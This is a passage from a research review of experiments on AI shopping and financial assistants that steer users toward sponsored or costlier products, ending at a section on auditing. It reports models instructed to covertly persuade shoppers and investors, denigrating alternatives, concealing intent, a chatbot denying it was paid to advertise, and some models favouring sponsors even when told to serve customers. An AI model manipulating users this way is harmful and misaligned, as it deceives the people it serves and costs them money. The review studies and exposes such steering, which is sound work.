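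This view has considerable merit. A business could hardly use a model that overrode instructions whenever it disagreed with them, and OpenAI's rules let Acme's assistant promote Acme's products. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the goal for AI agents and favours a wider range of interests and values. It also says that companies that have invested heavily in agents may expect them to serve the companies' commercial interests to some degree.

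*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) takes the opposite view, based on the law that people who act on behalf of others owe them loyalty. If an AI agent buys from a more expensive seller because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller, the user may still pay less than their maximum but doesn't get the best deal available. Secret instructions from the company would therefore put the agent at risk of breaching its duty. *AI loyalty* (2020), which took this position earlier, observes that each biased recommendation does relatively little harm, which helps explain why the problem has attracted so little attention.

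Sally Hubbard takes a middle position in the Open Markets Institute report *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* She asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a company. Acme's shop assistant could meet the second condition, but a booking assistant that recommends a sponsor's flight without disclosing the sponsorship would not.

The experiments suggest that obedience only partly explains why models favor sponsors. The payday-loan prompt asked for promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model could follow it fully and recommend no lender, as Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always did. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor's flight more often in most conditions, frequently in over 90% of trials.

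Most other models gave more weight to the customer's interests when instructed to, but many still fell well short of putting the customer first. In the replication, a similar instruction reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while a request from the customer for a table reduced them to zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that websites that deploy assistants should share responsibility for the assistants' recommendations with the companies that train the models.

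## Experiments with shoppers

Tests on models alone can't measure whether shoppers follow sponsored recommendations, so several research teams have had people shop with assistants that favoured certain products. In the largest of these experiments, most shoppers chose a sponsored product when the assistant tried to persuade them, and few noticed what it was doing.

### A bookshop with random sponsors

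Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no worse than the others on average, and a shopper unaffected by sponsorship would choose one about 20% of the time, which serves as the baseline.

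Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The rest talked to an assistant running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). It showed them five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the simplest version, the assistant put the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. In the persuasion version, it also had an instruction to persuade the shopper to choose the sponsored book.

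The researchers then varied how open the persuasion was. They warned some shoppers that the assistant would promote certain products, and labeled those products "Sponsored". With other shoppers, they told the assistant to hide its attempts to persuade them. The table gives the results.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy of detection | Change in the share keeping the book once told about the sponsorship |
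|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Assistant that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Assistant that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Placement alone had little effect. The search engine's 22.4% could easily be due to chance, and the assistant that only put sponsored books first did not do significantly better. Instructing that assistant to persuade raised its rate by 34 percentage points, and the five models were about equally effective.

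This matters for preferences stored in memory or in the weights, which don't have to include an instruction to persuade. If a planted note only moves a brand to the top of a neutral list, the experiment suggests that few people will change their choice. But assistants often say which product they would pick, and none of the five versions tested such a plain recommendation.

### How the assistants persuaded

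Salvi and colleagues classified the language that the assistants used for each book. In the persuasion version, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and for hardly any of the others. They also tied the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes far more often, and made favourable claims about its reception that could not be confirmed from the catalogue. They rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue.

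The assistants also described unsponsored books less favorably. They gave caveats and warnings about unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than about sponsored ones, and used flat, minimal descriptions for them 42 points more often. These two tactics were more closely associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise was. The association may not be causal, because the models chose their tactics in response to each shopper. Praise was also so common that the researchers could not tell how much it contributed. Still, a shopper on guard against a hard sell could miss much of the steering, because it lay in the lukewarm descriptions of the other books.

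Hiding the persuasion made it much less effective. The assistants gave the unsponsored books fuller descriptions and made fewer personal appeals, and their advantage over neutral placement fell from 34 points to 14. The share of shoppers who reported any bias also fell, from 22.3% to 14.6%. This trade-off makes little sense for a single sale, but a provider that wanted customers to return might accept it, since those who notice the steering could stop using the assistant.

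### A dollar instead of the book

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar. Depending on the version, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction, reasoning that people who had only been talked into a choice would have given it up more readily.

Indifference among the participants could also explain the result. About two thirds of them gave up a book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Most of them, steered or not, seem to have cared little which book they had chosen, and people who care little are probably easier to steer.

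The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study, named the sponsored books and let participants decide again. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. The search engine's users hardly changed their minds.

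Because of a logistical problem, participants received the price of the book in cash instead of the book. The researchers learned of this only after collecting the data, so all participants believed they would get a real book when they made their choice.

### Who notices

Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. In the persuasion version, the 22.3% who reported bias were right about 80% of the books they named. Detection was therefore low mainly because most participants reported no bias.

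In an earlier experiment, many more people noticed the steering. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the United Kingdom talked to an assistant running on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami and then said which they would buy. The assistant was instructed to subtly favour one of the novels. About 61% of participants said afterwards that it had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these correctly identified the book it favoured.

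It is surprising that 39% missed the steering, because several features of the experiment made it easier to notice. There were only two books, the researchers paid for correct answers about the steering, and they had told participants at the start that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

The steering worked even on participants who noticed it, although the effect appeared somewhat weaker. Some of them may have noticed only when the researchers asked, after they had chosen. Overall, reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. This figure compares steering towards one book with steering towards the other, so the average influence in each direction is half that, or 18 points. That is close to the 14 points that concealed persuasion added in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, despite the older model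 and the hypothetical purchase.

People also miss advertisements when they aren't shopping. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and gave it to 179 people for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For some participants, it inferred their interests from the conversation and included a suitable product in its answers. Between 67% and 88% of these participants noticed products or brands, depending on the version, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One noticed the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy.

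Participants rated the GPT-4o chatbot as more credible and helpful when it carried unlabelled advertisements than when it carried none. Tang and colleagues suspect that people mistook the promotional links for references. Each group had only about 30 members, and the study measured opinions of the chatbot rather than purchases.

### Whether labels and warnings help

In the bookshop, the warning and the labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points. This was not statistically significant, but the margins of error allow for anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so shoppers were not randomly assigned to see labels. Even with a 12-point reduction, shoppers would still have chosen sponsored books almost half the time, far more often than with placement alone.

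Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the assistant talked. The low detection score in the labelled version may have a similar cause, because shoppers who saw the label might not have described an openly sponsored book as evidence of bias. The assistants sometimes weakened the label further by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

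A label can also fail because users don't notice it. Tang and colleagues put a "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each answer that contained an advertisement. About half of the participants who received it didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. About 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, including one who typed "what? are you advertising products to me?" Another complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend letting users ask about advertisements and control them within the conversation, which would help only if the chatbot answered truthfully.

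A more informative disclosure halved a chatbot's persuasive effect in an experiment about politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without disclosure, the conversation moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, the shift was about the same, at 13.1 points, because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers also showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

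It is unclear why this disclosure worked so much better than the bookshop warning, which also told people that the assistant would promote something. Werner and colleagues' participants also knew that the assistant served a seller. But only Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read exactly what the chatbot would argue, what method it would use, and that it would try to conceal this. The study did not test these elements separately. People may also be more willing to defend their views on a political issue than a preference between two novels they haven't read. Nobody has tested whether showing shoppers the assistant's instructions would protect them equally well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

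The timing of warnings may also matter. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), warnings that appeared during the conversation made people less likely to follow manipulative recommendations but no better at reporting the manipulation, so detection scores alone don't show how well a safeguard protects people. An added step meant to make people think before deciding gave no detectable benefit.

### Spending and prices

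Choosing one book over another of similar price costs the shopper little. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) instead measured how much people spent. They gave 265 participants a budget of 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever was left. One group used ordinary online search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a customised version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

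All three groups with an assistant spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the customised version, averaging more than one euro, or about 7% of the budget. Amazon users did not rate the more expensive items higher, although such ratings are a rough measure of quality. Participants with assistants also reported less trust and found the task harder, so enthusiasm for the technology alone does not explain the extra spending.

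Zac and Gal attribute part of the extra spending to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put bestsellers first, while the assistants drew attention to established brands, which often charge more. The customised version also used slightly warmer language. It asked one participant who wanted a black T-shirt whether they wouldn't prefer "something that feels a little more premium".

Much of the increase over search was not commercial steering, because ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instruction to raise spending. Their preference for well-known brands is part of the baseline. The effect of the instruction is the difference between customised and ordinary ChatGPT, and it must be smaller than the full increase.

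*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports an experiment with 282 users of an American travel-planning service built on OpenAI's models. The researchers changed the assistant's standing instructions for two groups of users, telling it to be enthusiastic with one group and neutral and expressionless with the other. Both groups bought more subscriptions than users whose assistant had no instruction about tone, so it is hard to attribute the increase to enthusiasm. The experiment does show that a small change to instructions that users never see can affect what they pay for.

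### How far the bookshop resembles real shopping

Salvi and colleagues' design probably made shoppers easier to influence than usual. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so most had little information beyond what the assistant told them. The titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, so nearly any choice was reasonable. Someone buying a washing machine can read independent reviews and has more reason to, because a bad choice is expensive.

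In another respect, the design may understate the influence. A real advertiser would promote a book to people likely to enjoy it, but the experiment promoted books regardless of the reader's tastes. An assistant with months of notes about a person would also have far more information about them than one in its first conversation with them.

Random sponsorship makes the measurement of influence convincing, but it also prevents the experiment from measuring harm. Persuading someone to read one good novel instead of another leaves them about as well off. Shoppers might resist more if the sponsored product were clearly worse. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this possibility with investments.

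### Steering the same person again and again

The bookshop experiment took each participant about 11 minutes, whereas a persistent preference could affect the same person's purchases for months. None of these experiments steered the same shopper repeatedly, and apparently no published study has. Data from real use can't fill the gap yet. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) notes that advertisements inside a model's answers lack the large records of user behaviour available for other kinds of online advertising.

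Suppose someone makes 50 purchases a year with an assistant's help, and concealed persuasion raises the sponsored share by 14 percentage points. Seven of those purchases would go to a sponsor because of the persuasion. That number would rise to 14 purchases if the effect doubled as the assistant collected more information about the person, and would be close to zero if the effect disappeared after the first few purchases.

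The closest thing to a long-term study of product choice tested open persuasion about the environment. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) had 576 people choose between pairs of everyday products that were the same price but differed in how much packaging they had. Some people talked about sustainability with a text chatbot, others talked about it with a speaking on-screen character, and a control group had no conversation. The speaking characters raised the number of low-packaging choices by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four compared with the control group, while the text chatbot had no effect.

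About half of the participants returned two months later. Only those who had talked to an animated beluga whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group, by about 0.7 out of four. This group did not differ significantly from people who had talked to the other characters, and some participants had taken part in another session in between. The result shows that a conversation can still influence product choices weeks later. However, the characters promoted a principle rather than a brand, nobody bought anything, and the text chatbot, which most resembles today's shopping assistants, showed no effect.

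### Reasons for the effect to grow or fade

An assistant that knows someone well can make better personal appeals, which were among the tactics most closely associated with sponsored choices in the bookshop. The assistant's memory could also reinforce the steering. If a shopper accepts a sponsored brand once and the assistant saves this as a preference, the next recommendation of that brand will seem to reflect the shopper's own tastes.

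Growing trust is a less certain reason. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions in a row with the same adviser. They relied heavily on a reliable assistant from the start rather than gradually coming to trust it, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. If shoppers behave the same way, growing trust can add little to the effect of steering over time.

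The same experiments suggest that steering would fade only if something outside the conversation showed people that the advice was bad. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded only 21% of them on the last question, compared with 67% for one that had been right every time. When they didn't see the answers, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, and the one that had always been right did no better.

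Shoppers seldom get feedback this clear. A buyer finds out whether the recommended headphones work, but not whether the pair the assistant left out would have been better or cheaper. People should learn to distrust an assistant if the products it recommends fail badly, so a careful sponsor would do best to promote a product that is acceptable but overpriced or slightly inferior. Jones and colleagues used questions with one right answer, and people would find it even harder to learn from purchases that are partly a matter of taste.

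Other studies found that people's regard for AI systems declines a little over time. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), average trust fell slightly as people encountered a series of misleading explanations, although most reported the same level of trust at the end as at the beginning. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment from 2021 in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. They came to like it less and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much less capable than today's assistants, so the result may not apply to them.

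A shopper who discovers the steering could also reject the assistant altogether. A slightly smaller share of people kept their book after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, which is some evidence of this, but outside an experiment nobody reveals the sponsor. Steering towards acceptable products therefore seems more likely to persist than to wear off by itself. This judgement rests mainly on reasoning questions and a single bookshop session, so a direct test could easily overturn it.

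### What a study over many sessions would need

Such a study is practical. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 84.3% of participants assigned to an AI completed all 12 conversations with it over three weeks. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per group to detect a difference of around 10 points. To end with that many, a study would have to start with about 475 per group if 84.3% stayed, or 800 if half left, as in the packaging experiment.

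The assistant would need a memory, like the agent in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which received each person's earlier conversations as context from the second weekly session onwards. The researchers could then make the assistant favour one randomly chosen brand for each participant throughout the study, and give a control group the same assistant without the preference. Choosing the brand at random would help them avoid mistaking ordinary favourites, such as Brooks running shoes, for the assistant's influence.

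Each participant should stay in the same group throughout the experiment. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows mathematically that if people learn from experience when to rely on an algorithm, estimates can become more biased the longer an experiment runs. Someone who switched between a steered and a neutral assistant would apply what they learned from one to their sessions with the other.

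Participants would also have to spend real money and receive each product before the next session, so that they could learn from a bad purchase. Unlike the bookshop's sponsored products, some should be measurably worse or more expensive than the alternatives. Researchers should ask about bias only at the end, because asking after every session would put participants on their guard. Even then, participants who know that researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) warns.

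In the last session, the assistant should no longer have the sponsored preference. If the steered group still chooses the sponsor's brand more often than the control group, the assistant has changed what people want. If the difference disappears, the influence depended on the assistant's continued advice, and removing the preference from its memory or instructions would stop it.

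## Evidence on financial advice

When two funds hold the same shares and differ only in their fees, the more expensive one is worse for every investor. Researchers can therefore measure the harm of steering people toward it, which the bookshop experiment could not do because readers' tastes in novels differ. Greubel and colleagues had a chatbot promote the worse of two such funds. About 66% of the investors it advised chose that fund, compared with 36% of those who had no advice.

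Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 836 retail investors in the United Kingdom by the polling company Opinium. It found that 54% had used AI to get information about investments, and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. The respondents were all people who already invest, and the figures don't show how many acted on what they read.

Assistants may also affect whether people invest at all. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, an experiment with 374 people, access to a chatbot with no sponsor made participants more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it.

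### A fund that is worse in every outcome

Greubel and colleagues asked people to set up a savings plan with six periods. In each period, participants received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence. They first decided how much to put into a fund that tracked an invented share index, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Participants then saw the fees of two fund providers and picked a provider.

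Each provider took an order fee from every payment and a percentage of the fund's value at the end. For someone who pays in x each period, the final value is

R = (x − β)(1 − α)S

Here β is the order fee, α is the final charge, and S is the growth of the index over the six periods. Both funds track the same index, so S is the same for both. The fund with the larger value of (x − β)(1 − α) therefore pays more in every possible outcome, and the other is a dominated product regardless of the investor's attitude to risk.

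Suppose Provider 1 has the lower order fee and Provider 2 the lower final charge. Provider 1 is better if x is below

x̄ = [β₂(1 − α₂) − β₁(1 − α₁)] / (α₁ − α₂)

and Provider 2 is better if x is above it. As an invented example, let Provider 1 charge 1 unit per order and 10% at the end, and let Provider 2 charge 5 units and 2%. The threshold is (4.9 − 0.9) / 0.08 = 50. Someone who pays in 100 units each period keeps 99 × 0.90 = 89.1 with Provider 1 and 95 × 0.98 = 93.1 with Provider 2, before any growth. Someone who pays in 30 keeps 26.1 with Provider 1 and only 24.5 with Provider 2, because a flat fee takes a larger share of a small payment.

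In the experiment, one provider charged 2 units plus 9%, and the other charged 6 units plus 3%, so the threshold was about 66.7. Participants had to choose x before they saw these fees, so each had one correct answer before any advice began.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose correctly. Many of them may have just picked the lower percentage. That choice was right above the threshold, where 88% chose correctly, and wrong below it, where only 28% did.

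### How far the chatbot moved investors

Some of the investors could exchange up to ten messages with a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. For each investor, the researchers picked one provider at random and instructed the chatbot to subtly steer the investor towards it without revealing that it was doing so. In another version, they presented the chatbot as a tool belonging to the investor's bank. They told these investors that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which provider the investor chose.

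Another group of investors took advice from human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. Most of the advisers were ordinary participants, but 200 said they worked as financial advisers. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better provider.

| Source of advice | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the dominated provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
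| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered that share by 29.3 points when it promoted the dominated one.

However, the 29.3 points understate the effect of the steering if the investor would otherwise have had an honest assistant. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini the same problem 1,000 times and asked only for the better provider, it was right 99% of the time, so the biased instruction took good advice away from investors as well as giving them bad advice. The full loss is closer to 52.8 points, the gap between telling the chatbot to promote the better fund and telling it to promote the worse one. That may be somewhat too large, since an honest chatbot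 might argue for the better fund less insistently than one instructed to promote it.

Steering investors took very little conversation. They most often sent a single message, and the chatbot was instructed to reply in at most three short sentences. Investors steered to the dominated fund were fairly satisfied, rating the advice 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 when the chatbot promoted the better fund. A provider that relied on complaints to find bad advice would probably miss most of it.

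Among investors above the threshold, who would have done well alone, the share choosing correctly fell from 88% to 48% when the chatbot promoted the dominated fund. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. However, some of these investors may have known only a rule of thumb, and literacy did help a little. Among investors whom the chatbot steered toward the dominated fund, each additional correct answer on a four-question test was associated with a chance of choosing the better fund about 5 percentage points higher.

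Investors below the threshold had the most to gain. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, the share who chose correctly rose from 28% to between 74% and 86%, depending on how the researchers presented it. A general warning against taking financial advice from chatbots would deprive these people of a large benefit.

The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than the ordinary participants in both directions. The difference between the chatbot and the professionals at promoting the dominated fund was under 4 points and could be due to chance. Even if a chatbot is only as persuasive as a professional, it can talk to many customers at once and follow the same instruction with each.

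Greubel and colleagues could not establish why the chatbot was more persuasive. The number of messages and the broad types of argument didn't account for the gap. GPT-5 mini's ratings of each conversation's persuasiveness accounted for much of it, but the same model had written the chatbot's advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar ratings, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 mini's ratings were simply biased towards its own advice.

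### A bonus, but for which fund?

Telling investors about the bank's interest made no measurable difference. When the chatbot promoted the dominated fund, the bank version and the neutral version differed by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so a modest protective effect is still possible.

The disclosure was also vague. It told investors that their choice would affect somebody's bonus, but not which provider would trigger it, so a suspicious investor could not tell which fund to favour. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. The experiment supports that view for a general notice, but it did not test a specific statement such as "the bank earns more if you choose this fund", which would at least tell investors which recommendation to distrust.

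### Advisers who earn commissions

A biased AI assistant often replaces a biased human adviser. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to meet financial advisers as clients, each with a prepared portfolio. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that benefited the adviser, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Advisers often reinforced these mistakes. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

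Life insurance agents in India did worse. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, hired people to visit agents and ask for a recommendation. The choice was mainly between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with saving and earns the agent much more. In a 2013 draft, Anagol and colleagues calculate that term insurance and a separate savings account can provide over six times the value of a whole life policy. Agents recommended products that were worse than an available alternative 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the test. In 60 pilot visits, they gave the right advice only 9% of the time.

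Whole life insurance is dominated only for customers who can save separately, and it may suit someone who otherwise wouldn't save. The researchers allowed for this by having some visitors describe needs that whole life insurance would meet. They also varied which product visitors claimed to prefer. The agents responded as much to visitors' stated beliefs as to their needs, even when correcting a belief would have earned a higher commission, apparently because agreeing with customers helps close sales. An AI assistant could fail in the same way by deferring to a preference in its memory that the user never held.

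Competition improved the agents' advice. They were more likely to recommend a suitable product if the visitor mentioned having already spoken to another agent. Visitors who seemed to know less about insurance got worse recommendations.

The cleanest evidence from real purchases concerns reverse convertibles, bonds that pay a fixed rate of interest but repay the investor in shares instead of money if the price of a particular share falls too far. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, found that banks often issued two of these bonds that were identical except for the interest rate, and that brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the one with the lower rate.

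In an earlier draft, Egan (2014) describes two one-year bonds that JPMorgan Chase issued on the same day in 2008, both linked to Microsoft's share price. One paid 11.25% and the other 9%. The bank paid brokers a 2.15% fee for selling the better bond and 3.09% for selling the worse one, and customers bought more than ten times as much of the worse one.

Commissions were only part of the problem, because customers who bought the worse bond probably didn't know the better one existed. Egan's model of the market suggests that aligning brokers' interests with their customers' would raise risk-adjusted returns by 0.8 percentage points, but that customers would still struggle to find the best product. An honest assistant could do much of that searching for them, but a steered one could make the problem worse, because users would assume it had already searched.

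This record is a low standard for an assistant to beat. Someone who would otherwise have gone to one of the Indian agents might be better off even with a chatbot that favors one insurer, if it recommends the right kind of policy. Someone who would otherwise have bought a cheap index fund without advice is less likely to benefit from a biased chatbot.

### When disclosure makes human advice worse

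Disclosing a conflict of interest, the obvious remedy, can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paid people to estimate the value of a jar of coins accurately. Advisers with better information about the jar sent them suggestions, and some of these advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, so they earned less than they did without disclosure, while the advisers earned more.

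Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse one. Of the choosers who received bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose this interest and 81% when the adviser did. Choosers trusted the advice less after disclosure, but felt uncomfortable refusing it, since that would imply that the adviser was corrupt. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, calls this pressure the burden of disclosure.

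People seem less likely to feel this embarrassment with a chatbot. A disclosure notice also doesn't change a model's instructions, unless the operator rewrites them to make the model push its recommendations harder. These differences may explain why disclosure did no visible harm in Greubel and colleagues' experiment. In both the coin-jar and the chatbot experiments, however, people discounted biased advice too little.

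Disclosure does not always lead human advisers to give worse advice. Much of the early research used volunteers playing the part of an adviser, but in *Behavioural economics*, an interview published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Sah says that practising physicians and financial advisers gave better advice when they had to disclose their conflicts. A chatbot doesn't have a professional's standards or reputation to keep up, so any such improvement would have to come from the company that writes its instructions.

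From July 2010, India required insurance agents to disclose their commissions on one type of product, life insurance linked to shares. A 2013 draft by Anagol and colleagues compares visits to agents just before and just after the change. Agents became much less likely to recommend that product and turned to whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. Companies that pay to influence AI assistants could likewise switch to forms of payment that a rule does not cover.

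A second opinion may help more than a disclosure notice. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from an unconflicted one, but only if they received both opinions together, each with an accurate statement of the adviser's interests, and the bias was obvious. A user can consult a second AI assistant in a minute, usually for free. However, models often share preferences, so agreement between two assistants is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent advisers.

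### Bad advice that nobody paid for

Assistants also make financial mistakes without any commercial influence. The University of St. Gallen's *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks* describes a study in which researchers asked three language models to build portfolios for fictional investors and compared the results with a cheap global index fund. The university warns that models can repeat or amplify the investment biases in their training text. The preference for large companies that Lee and colleagues found is one such bias.

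Human advisers make honest mistakes too. Greubel and colleagues cite research in which advisers put their own money into the same costly products they recommended to clients. Reuter and Schoar (2024) argue in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* that researchers have focused on conflicts of interest, but that the cost of giving advice and the mistaken beliefs of clients and advisers also limit the quality of advice.

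Even a recommendation of a dominated fund doesn't prove that anyone arranged it. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the instruction was clearly the cause, because the chatbot's advice changed direction with the instruction and the chatbot almost never recommended a dominated fund without it.

A more capable model, or one with a calculator and a full list of fees, should make fewer unintentional mistakes. These improvements would not prevent steering, and might make the model's arguments for the dominated fund more convincing.

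### From one choice to thirty years of saving

Small differences in fees matter because they reduce the return every year. Suppose someone invests $10,000 for 30 years in a fund whose shares return 6% a year before fees. With a fee of 0.2%, the money grows at 5.8% a year to about $54,300, and with a fee of 1%, it grows at 5% to about $43,200. The higher fee costs the investor about $11,000, more than the original investment.

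Real fee differences can be larger. Egan mentions two funds that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with annual fees of 0.17% and 2.28%. On the same assumptions, the investment would grow to about $54,700 in the first fund and $29,900 in the second. Egan cautions that such funds may differ in other ways, so the more expensive one isn't necessarily a dominated product in the strict sense.

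An investor may never notice the loss, because share prices commonly move by far more than 0.8% in a year and the expensive fund will still do well in good years. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants, who followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. Seeing interim returns weakened this preference, because the returns distracted participants from the quality of the recommendation. Returns are a poor guide to whether an assistant gave good advice, at least over short periods.

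A savings plan continues until somebody changes it, so a single biased answer can be costly even if the assistant never repeats it. The cost depends on how soon the investor corrects the mistake. In the example with fees of 0.2% and 1%, someone who moved to the cheaper fund after five years would end up about $2,000 short after 30 years, instead of $11,000. A persistent preference could prevent that correction. If the investor asks the same assistant after five years whether to switch, the note or training that biased the first answer can bias the second too.

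Greubel and colleagues' experiment can't show how many people would lose such sums, because little money depended on the choice. Under its rules, choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested all 100 units about 6 pence on average, and the average loss was below 9 pence for any amount invested. Few people would take much trouble to avoid that loss. People investing their retirement savings would have more reason to check the fees themselves or ask someone else, so the 29-point effect may be too high an estimate for large investments.

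The experiment also made the choice easier than real investing by showing the investor both funds and all their fees. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant to recommend a pension fund may see only the funds it mentions, and has no threshold formula to check them against. Greubel and colleagues' suggestions for future research include real products and repeated conversations.

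## How systematic steering can be detected

Greubel and colleagues could tell which advice was bad because one of their two funds was worse in every outcome. Most recommendations can't be checked this way. Brooks running shoes are a sensible suggestion whether the assistant learned the preference by accident, read it in a planted note or followed a sponsor's instruction. Shoppers seldom notice steering partly because each of them sees only one answer that is easy to defend.

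An auditor therefore has to collect many answers and compare them with answers given without the suspected influence. Some methods need only an ordinary account, while others need records that only the provider has.

### Repeating the question

The simplest audit is to ask an assistant the same question many times and count how often each brand appears. Anyone who can use the assistant can do this. Żatuchin calls it the Dice Roll Method, because one answer reveals as little about an assistant as one roll does about whether a die is fair.

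How many times an auditor needs to repeat a question depends on what they are comparing. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of answers from three models to 250 different questions, about 84% of the variation in how many brands an answer named came from differences between the questions and models, and 16% from chance differences between repeats. When Gemini answered five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts, chance accounted for about 93% of the variation.

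Żatuchin recommends a pilot of about ten repeats, followed by the rule

n = 4 × (variance between repeats) / (variance between questions)

The rule chooses the number of repeats, n, at which 80% of the variation in the average counts reflects real differences between the questions. It gives one repeat for the 250 questions and 56 for the gift questions, but there is so little gift data that the right number for those could be far higher. An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of repeats. Żatuchin withdrew them because they were based on synthetic data that the analysis code had substituted for the real answers.

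Counting brands is also error-prone. Żatuchin's first count included brand names that appeared inside other words, so it recorded the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. The corrected figure was 437.

### Changing the wording, the order and the names

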